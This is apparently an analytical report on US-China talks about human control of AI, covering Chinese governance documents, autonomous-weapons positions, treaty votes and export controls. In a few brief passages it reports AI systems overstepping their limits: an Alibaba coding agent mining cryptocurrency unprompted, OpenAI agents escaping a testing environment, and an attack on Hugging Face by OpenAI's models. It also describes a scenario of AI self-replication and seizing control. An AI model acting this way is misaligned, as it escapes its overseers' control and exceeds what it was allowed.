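Politics in Washington may also have favoured a limited agreement. Business Standard reported that an espionage investigation linked to the chip maker Nvidia had emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter export controls on China. An arrangement to share AI methods with Beijing would then have been hard to defend. A promise to keep humans in charge of wars is easier to defend because hardly anyone disagrees with it.

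However, the distinction between military and civilian AI leaves some incidents outside Bessent's military understanding. One example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which no army had launched. Xi's appeal, taken literally, covers such an incident. The American response to the civilian half of the appeal still consists of the AI Dialogue, the incident channel, and the guardrails Trump mentioned, whose meaning is unclear.

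### From Shenzhen to Miami

Neither government seems to have added much in the two weeks after the summit. Udinmwen still reported in a headline on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Nobody had said which operations count as major, what a human must do to be involved, or which officials would settle a dispute.

China had promised another round of the AI Dialogue in November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or that the presidents' own conversation would count as one. The incident channel had no announced start date. Unpublicised working-level contacts may still have taken place that month, as the first round in New York became public only through brief remarks by officials.

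Washington's public follow-up was mostly about competition. In the CNBC interview, Bessent defended the new limits on China's remote access to American chips and said he approached the relationship from "a very realistic point of view". By then the White House website listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the president's top priorities.

The next chance to put something in writing is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the unresolved issues are mainly about trade. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of imports from each side. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected the presidents to settle those cuts and the future of the tariff truce in Miami. BigGo Finance reported that they had already agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce, but Bessent highlighted no specific results from the trade discussion, so the Reuters account is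 safer to rely on.

Neither government has publicly promised an AI agreement for Miami. One sentence in a joint text would be enough to show that Xi accepts what Bessent described. The two governments can produce such a text quickly when they want to. On the afternoon of the Shenzhen talks, they joined Russia in a written statement that, according to EconoTimes, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

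## How the appeal fits China's published positions on AI governance

Chinese official documents had used the wording of Xi's appeal to Trump for at least five years before the Shenzhen meeting, first in guidance for researchers and companies. Xi used it before an international audience in Shanghai in July 2026 and at the White House two months later. In most of these texts, the phrase appears alongside demands about the United Nations, developing countries and trade in technology. Xi's sentence to Trump on 19 November included none of these.

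### The phrase in Chinese documents from 2021 to 2025

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI that refer to human control and come close to defining it. Under the norms, which carry no penalties, people must be able to refuse an AI service, stop using it when they like and halt an AI system at any time.

At a UN Security Council briefing in July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, recommended giving priority to safety and to human control of AI systems, according to *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

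Three months later, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing, Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China's main statement of principles on the subject. Its clause on control is addressed to "R&D entities", meaning the laboratories and companies that develop AI. They should make their systems more explainable and predictable, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. Under this clause, the developer of an AI agent for a power grid would have to make it controllable before any power company bought it. In his appeal to Trump, Xi gave the task to the two governments instead.

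The Chinese text of the clause uses the same words for "always under human control" as Xi's sentence of 19 November. The drafters seem to have returned to this standard wording in November, which probably explains the switch from *guankong* to *kongzhi* in the readouts.

In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document. Circulation gave every UN member the text without committing any of them to it.

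China's next big international text on AI left out human control. On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The plan mentions "ensuring safety and controllability" without saying who should do the controlling. Its one point on AI safety calls for risk assessments, testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and arrangements for sharing information about AI threats and responding to emergencies. Most of the other points are about spreading AI through data centres, open-source software, factories and public services.

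### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Seven weeks later, on 15 September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, released much more detailed guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. They were TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories and universities contributed, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

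The first version of the Framework, from September 2024, already described a future AI system that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. Version 2.0 gave the danger more prominence by putting loss of control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. It says that a "human control system should be established at critical stages" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

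They also applied the term "loss of control" to dangerous knowledge. Because models learn from enormous amounts of text, the drafters feared that extremists could use them to find out about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is misuse, and a stop button would not prevent it if the extremists themselves controlled the model. Their remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data.

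For systems that stop obeying people, they recommended "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in "extreme situations".

In software, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a process when a measurement passes a set limit. For example, if a grid agent tried to disconnect four districts within a minute, the breaker could suspend it before an engineer noticed. One-click control would give the engineer a single command to stop the agent and return the grid to manual operation. The breaker is faster, but it catches only the kinds of behaviour its designers anticipated. An engineer can also use the single command to stop unexpected behaviour, but only if they are watching and understand what is happening.

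These measures are far more specific than anything Xi has asked of Trump. They give people authority over the most important decisions and a way to shut the system down, and they leave routine decisions to the machine. The hard part is deciding which decisions count as critical. The drafters left much of that work to each industry's regulators, who are supposed to adapt a grading system to their own field. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes its five levels, which run from low to "extremely serious". An AI system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what it does and how widely people use it. An agent that runs a national grid would presumably rank near the top.

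The Framework is weaker on open-weight models. It acknowledges that criminals could use them to train malicious models and that defects in one model could spread to the many others built on it. It proposes assessing such flaws more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer call the countermeasures "unsatisfying". That seems fair, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its circuit breaker.

Chinese commentators treated the attention to loss of control as a real change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. China Daily quotes Wang calling this a "major leap". The commentary appeared on the regulator's website, so its praise is unsurprising. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also considered the treatment of extreme risks one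 of the most important updates. But the Framework covers nearly thirty risks, and neither commentator's praise shows how high the Chinese leadership ranks loss of control among them.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework was written mainly for Chinese officials and developers. The regulator released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. But the regulator also published an English version, and said in its announcement that it hoped to advance cooperation between governments (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). If Sheehan and Singer are right, Chinese engineers and regulators were working out what human control requires a year before Xi put it to Trump, so it is more than a phrase for foreign audiences.

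### Xi's Shanghai speech and the July 2026 statement

The World AI Conference of July 2026 produced the closest thing to a successor to the 2025 Action Plan, and the text again mentioned human control. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The embassy's English version of the Shenzhen readout uses exactly the same words. Near the end of the July speech, Xi said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

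In Shanghai, right after the sentence on control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a complaint about one government using security as a reason to hold back another. He did not name the United States, but Washington justifies its export controls on national security grounds.

The organisers also issued a 15-point chair's statement on the conference. Such a statement is the host's account, and the other participants do not sign it. The seventh point of the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, as published by Jiemian, repeats the 2023 formula that AI must always remain under human control. The next two points are more specific about the systems the host had in mind.

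One is about frontier models, the most capable ones. Leading AI companies should develop them "with prudence" and equip them with guardrails, because they could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The other is about AI agents, which must have "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries" and ways to trace their actions and warn of risks. A power company could meet these conditions without having an engineer approve each command, by letting its agent start generators but never disconnect a hospital, and by logging every command.

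The conference's other outcome documents included an *International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan*, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

### What Chinese law requires and what officials only recommend

Chinese law requires much less human control than these documents recommend. Sheehan and Singer find that China has adopted binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

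The two kinds of control overlap in one binding rule. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend content online have had to maintain ways for staff to intervene manually. This requirement appears in a clause about what users see on home pages and lists of trending searches. It gives staff control over the algorithm, but mainly so that the company can control what it displays.

China's rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, come closer to what Xi described. Institutions that want to develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks must submit the project for an additional expert review. A grid agent would probably need this review. But the reviewers examine the research project, and the rules do not require an engineer to be in charge of the finished agent. In July 2026 Chinese officials promised to speed up key standards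 and run a pilot programme for AI ethics review, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

The Framework is only guidance. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard on generative AI that took effect on 1 November 2025, is also formally guidance. The "T" in its "GB/T" number marks it as a recommended standard. It deals largely with training data and the output of services such as chatbots. Chinese regulators can still give a recommended standard practical force by using it when deciding whether to let a company launch a product.

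The conditions for AI agents in the July 2026 statement are not binding, and no general Chinese law seems to make them compulsory. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expected Beijing to work on guardrails for agents while speeding up their use. Lee thinks Chinese leaders see agents as a chance to leap ahead, so they may not want to put that chance at risk with strict rules.

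Xi asked Trump to "ensure" human control of AI, which Chinese law does not yet appear to guarantee for AI systems in general. This could change quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Standards for labelling AI-generated content, which grew out of the first Framework, had already taken effect.

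### The United Nations, equal rights and technology barriers

China's published positions on AI are as much about who takes part in governing the technology, and who may have it, as about safety.

China's published positions all give the UN a role, although the wording varies. In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The 2025 Action Plan called the UN "the main channel" for implementing an existing UN agreement on digital technology, and Guo used the same phrase for AI governance in September 2026. In Shanghai, Xi used weaker wording, referring to the UN's "important role", while the chair's statement called that role "central".

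China also backs the two UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted to "make human control a technical reality — not a slogan". A government can therefore support human control without siding with China. The Korea Times (2026) also quotes Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the summit, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI". The disagreement with Washington is mostly about whether an international body should help govern AI.

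The Initiative states that all countries should have the same right to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The words "social system" protect one-party states such as China from being left out because of how they are governed. Beijing can use the principle to argue against export controls, but it could conflict with the call for human control. If a government could no longer reliably stop an AI system it was running, its neighbours would want it to disconnect the system. The government could answer that it has an equal right to use AI and that they must respect its sovereignty, another principle in the Initiative. China's documents contain no rule for settling that dispute.

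Of its positions on AI governance, Beijing has backed access for developing countries with the most specific promises. Xi said in Shanghai that China would offer them 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for more than a hundred countries. He also promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings and to develop AI centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that Chinese ministries released a plan the same day for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

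China's objection to blocs also goes back to 2023, when the Initiative opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" as a way to keep other countries from developing AI. It likewise opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The 2025 Action Plan is gentler and asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

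Foreign Ministry spokespeople apply this position to Washington's latest actions. On 19 August 2026, Lin Jian answered a question about a letter the United States had sent to countries that had signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". The headline of CRI's *외교부 "AI 문제에서 진영 가르기·대립 반대"* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry: against dividing into camps and confrontation on AI") summarizes his reply. Mao's objection to "exclusive small circles" three days before the Shenzhen talks therefore restated a standing Chinese position, in nearly the same words China had used in 2023.

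### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional project in AI governance is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). A treaty followed less than a year later.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary does not mention human control, or any power for WAICO to inspect AI systems or order them to be switched off.

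The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

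By November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members of WAICO. The figure of 29 may leave out China, since China, the 29 and the eight later signatories add up to 38. At least five of APEC's 21 members (Brunei, China, Indonesia, Russia and Vietnam) had joined WAICO by the time Xi hosted the forum. Four other APEC members had just signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains.

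WAICO only partly fits the 2023 Initiative, in which China supported talks on an institution within the UN framework. But Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. Beijing can reply that the treaty follows the purposes of the UN Charter, that membership is open to every country and that Guterres attended the signing. Still, WAICO adds another forum to a field that Chinese officials call fragmented. The state newspaper Economic Daily made that complaint in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("Action is what matters in global AI governance"), a commentary welcoming China's ratification of the WAICO treaty.

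The Standing Committee of China's legislature had ratified it on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Three days later Guo said China was the first member to do so. The financial news outlet Yicai reported that he promised to push for WAICO to start operating, with a focus on projects and training for developing countries. So WAICO was still being set up ten days before Xi met Trump, and the work Guo described for it was mainly about access to AI.

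### What Xi repeated to Trump and what he left out

The table compares China's main positions with what Xi said about AI to Trump in Shenzhen, as reported in the Chinese readout.

| Position | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi to Trump, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure it | "Controllability" only | Countries should ensure it | The two countries should ensure it |
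| Misuse and other risks | Prevent misuse, test systems by level of risk | Assess risks, share information, prepare for emergencies | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Prevent "security risks" |
| United Nations | Discuss a new institution within its framework | "Main channel" | "Important role" | Not mentioned |
| Developing countries | More say and more assistance | Access to infrastructure, data and training | Training places, centres, weather warnings | Not mentioned |
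| Barriers and blocs | Opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures | Remove technology barriers | Opposes "overstretching" national security | Not mentioned |

In his appeal, Xi included China's published positions on safety but left out the rest, which Washington had already rejected or would find hardest to accept.

Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University had proposed a division of labour that fits this pattern. Their *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), written around the time of the May summit, argues that talks between China and the US should mainly handle risks, such as misuse, miscalculation and emergencies, and that wider international meetings should work on making AI governance inclusive. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering three topics for their talks, including the failure or loss of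 control of frontier models. On this view, Xi had no need to raise WAICO or training for developing countries with Trump, because he could do so elsewhere.

The November sentence adds nothing to the wording of China's position, but Xi's audience had changed since 2023. The Initiative left human control to developers, and in Shanghai Xi asked all countries to ensure it. At the White House and in Shenzhen he asked both the United States and China to do so, and in Shenzhen he also wanted them to coordinate.

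Xi also asked for less than his own officials' guidance, which already recommended final human authority at critical stages, circuit breakers and limits on what agents may decide. Any of these would have given Trump a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

Beijing had not given up the positions that Xi left out of the appeal. That morning, he had spoken to the APEC leaders against discrimination in science and technology.

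## China's position on human control of weapons and nuclear decisions

China had taken positions on human control of weapons before Bessent described the presidents' agreement on 20 November. In 2024 Xi agreed with an American president that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had also explained its views on other weapons in papers to the United Nations. In a 2022 paper, it applied the phrase "always under human control" to weapons and explained what that required.

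### The Lima statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Both governments have therefore put the nuclear principle in writing, which neither has done for the agreement Bessent described.

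The principle of human control over nuclear weapons was easy to accept. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI that control, and he called human control "a good place to start". The United States had adopted a similar rule for its own forces in 2022.

The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. If an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile and recommended retaliation, a president with ten minutes to decide and no other information would still be in control as the Lima statement defines it. The statement also does not cover an AI system that picks targets for conventional missiles, even if one target is a base for nuclear submarines and hitting it could start a nuclear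 war.

According to the White House, the two leaders also stressed in Lima the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This broader statement applies to every kind of weapon but doesn't require anything specific. The phrase probably came from Beijing, which had used the same words in a position paper three years earlier.

### The 2021 position paper

China presented that paper in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. It was China's first position paper on regulating military AI, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation.

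The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that weapon systems "must be under human control". It calls only for "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, which makes this ability a goal rather than a strict requirement. It also says countries should hold humans ultimately responsible for what AI does, train operators, and avoid using technologies with potentially serious consequences too early, and should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.

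The paper also contains China's usual complaints about technology barriers and the overuse of national security.

In the paper, China asked for restraint while defending every country's right to develop advanced weapons, and it did not name a weapon it would give up itself. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) is right about this gap, which is the main one, but too harsh in calling the paper "gibberish", since a duty to keep weapons under human control does mean something. Chinese diplomats still stand by the paper, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited in a 2025 statement calling for a "people-centered approach" to military AI.

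### Five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

In 2018, China suggested a definition of autonomous weapons with five features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes as "somewhat narrow". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to a group of government experts under the CCW, uses the same features to separate "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones. China suggested that countries consider a legal ban on weapons that have all five, with the protocol that prohibits lasers designed to blind people as the model.

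Suppose an army sends out a drone to destroy tanks. The drone searches an area, chooses its targets and attacks without human approval, but an officer can recall it by radio.

| Feature | What it means in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient explosive charge and the means to use it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, because the officer can step in |
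| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, its software is fixed |

The drone has at most two of the five features, so China would not ban it, and would consider it acceptable if its use also complied with the laws of war. China wrote that acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous but are "always under human control", meaning that people can use them reliably and suspend them at any time. The officer would not have to approve the drone's targets, or even know what they were. As China explained it for weapons, the phrase that Xi later used with Trump requires that people be able to suspend a weapon, but not that they approve each attack. China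 submitted the paper in English, so the wording does not depend on a later translation.

If the enemy jams the radio link, the officer can no longer recall the drone. It is then lethal, acts alone and cannot be stopped, but it still tells tanks from other vehicles and does not learn. The drone fits neither category in China's paper, because it lacks two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon and nobody can suspend it, as an acceptable weapon requires. This is a serious gap, because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

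Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, because it would attack indiscriminately, continue after being ordered to stop and change its behaviour in ways its own side did not expect. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A ban on such weapons would therefore require China and every other country to give up very little.

China argues that broader bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and that autonomy in one part of an attack, such as finding a target, does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. It would let each country set its own rules for acceptable weapons. At the expert talks, China presented the five features as a package, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it could allow autonomous weapons that injure people without killing them.

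The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a much wider ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. If the drone hunted soldiers instead of tanks, Türk's ban would cover it even with a working recall button, but China's would not.

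### Declarations and votes

China has also taken positions on texts that other countries drafted. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed the first text, a fairly general call to action issued in The Hague. The United States endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the text issued in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed. None of the REAIM texts is legally binding.

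The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives vote totals in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| UN First Committee resolution, November 2023 (164–5–8) | Abstained | In favour |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
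| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN First Committee resolution, October 2026 (163–5–9) | Not among the five against | Against |
| CCW mandate, Geneva, November 2026 (by consensus) | Accepted | Accepted, after weakening the text |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* lists China among the states that abstained in the first vote on autonomous weapons, and *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) lists the United States among the supporters. Support for the resolutions barely changed afterwards. They received 161 votes in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*; *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

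By October 2026 the United States had joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China either supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote. The United States is now more openly opposed to these resolutions than China, the reverse of their positions in 2023.

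A vote in the First Committee commits a government to very little, though. In 2025, according to United Nations voting records, China voted for a resolution on carrying out the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although it has never joined that treaty. The United States abstained on the resolution.

China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW. Its *Working paper* (2025) describes the CCW as playing an "irreplaceable role". The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a new rule. China can support a ban in principle knowing that Russia or the United States may block it, and China could also block a wider ban itself.

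The CCW's latest review conference was held in Geneva the same week as the Shenzhen summit. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). American and Russian delegates weakened the draft over several days. The text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 am on Saturday 21 November. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were gone by 3.30 am. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force they left open, and the talks will continue for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the session ended just before 5 am.

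Bessent gave his CNBC interview on the Friday, hours before the Geneva conference ended. The US government was praising an agreement with China on human involvement while resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible if the United States is willing to promise that people will decide whether it starts a war, but not to limit the weapons they then use. China's papers leave almost as much freedom over weapons, although China supports a binding ban on the narrow class of autonomous weapons it defines.

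### How far the Chinese military might delegate

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) may plan differently from what China's diplomats tell foreign governments. But even China's 2022 working paper gives military reasons for delegating to machines. It describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on people and outside resources, so that weapons can survive on the battlefield and carry out missions humans have assigned. Under that description, machines may do much of the work once humans have chosen the mission.

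Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. One of them thought commanders would have to hand much of their decision-making to machines. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and finds Chinese defence experts more cautious. They worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and whether they could trust AI systems in combat.

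The two findings are compatible, since the PLA may want to delegate more than its technology yet allows. If so, some of its caution could fade as its systems improve. The leadership also wants to keep the decision to start a war for itself, which is a more lasting reason for caution. However, journal articles are not orders, and neither report shows what authority the PLA has given its systems.

### What a rule on "major military actions" would add

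A shared rule like the one Bessent described would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to large conventional operations. It would also be a commitment to the United States, whereas China's papers are proposals to all countries that let each regulate its own acceptable weapons. AsiaOne reported that the agreement also required "other safeguards", but Bessent named none in the remarks AsiaOne quoted.

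The rule would not affect the tank-hunting drone, because its attack on a few vehicles is too small to be a major action. China's papers deal with individual weapons like this one, so a rule on major actions would supplement them.

A rule that a human must order any strike would matter mainly at the start of an operation. Suppose an AI system detects dozens of enemy missile launchers preparing to fire and orders a conventional strike on all of them, and a general has thirty seconds to cancel it. China's 2022 paper could allow the weapons, because they hit specific military targets and a person can suspend the attack. The rule would prohibit this arrangement because the AI system orders the strike. China's published positions on weapons contain no clear requirement of this kind outside the nuclear case.

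But Bessent said only that a human must be "involved", and the general with thirty seconds to cancel arguably is. If that is enough, the rule would add little to the off switch that China already asks for. For the rule to add something substantial, the two governments would have to agree that a person must give the order, and decide how large an operation must be before the rule applies.

They would also need a way to ask each other about a suspicious attack. The two sides agreed to sign the September memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The memorandum could provide a way to do this, but only if the side being asked answers. Beijing has often cut off military contacts to show displeasure with Washington, as it did in August 2022, according to *Three Takeaways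 From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023).

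## Explanations of why China makes the appeal

Analysts, journalists and officials have offered five main reasons why Xi presses Trump on human control of AI. China may fear that AI could harm it, want relief from export controls, or want to be seen as a responsible power. It may also hope to slow the United States, which is ahead in AI, or want AI kept under the Communist Party's authority. Several could be true at once. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe its motives, but each motive would lead China to behave somewhat differently, and much of that behaviour is public.

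### Fear of AI, and of American models in particular

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributed a change of mood in Beijing in the spring of 2026 to Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had given Mythos only a limited release, and the model's ability to find flaws in software had alarmed governments. Lee wrote in the DigiChina forum after the May summit that Chinese officials at first took Mythos for American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed.

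If such a model finds a flaw in software that ports around the world use to move containers, an American port with access to the model can repair the flaw within days. A Chinese port without access has to wait until somebody publishes the flaw or uses it in an attack.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, expressed a similar fear in an essay published on 13 September. He wrote that "certain countries" could now use American AI models to mass-produce cyber weapons, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The article also lists AI incidents that caused alarm in China. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. In March 2026 the Chinese government warned of data leaks from a popular AI agent and banned state employees from using it. In September, after OpenAI disclosed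 that thousands of its agents had escaped a testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

Fear of American hackers would explain why Xi wants to guard against security risks, and fear of runaway agents would explain why he also asks for human control.

A government with these fears would test its own models, restrict the ones that misbehave and ask its rival for warnings. China has done all three to some extent, counting the March ban and the incident channel. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes tests developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his own company's. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has told state media that models should not keep improving themselves without human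 involvement.

China could also have asked for access to the American tools. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, wanted Washington to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. The Chinese accounts of the September and November talks do not show Xi asking for anything similar, perhaps because he expected a refusal. Fear of AI is still the explanation with the most direct evidence, since Chinese officials have expressed it to Chinese readers as well as to Americans.

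### Relief from export controls

On one view, the appeal opens a negotiation in which Beijing expects chips in return for its cooperation. Singer calls such a bargain "chips for safety" and thinks Washington should reject it. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Singer writes, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. *Deep mutual distrust* reports that China has often made easier chip sales a condition for talking about AI.

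Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them. For example, a company in Hangzhou can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the result without importing any hardware. The American restrictions of 16 November are aimed at this indirect access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the new rule the latest step to limit China's use of American chips for training its best models.

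*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, and to their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach that limit. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

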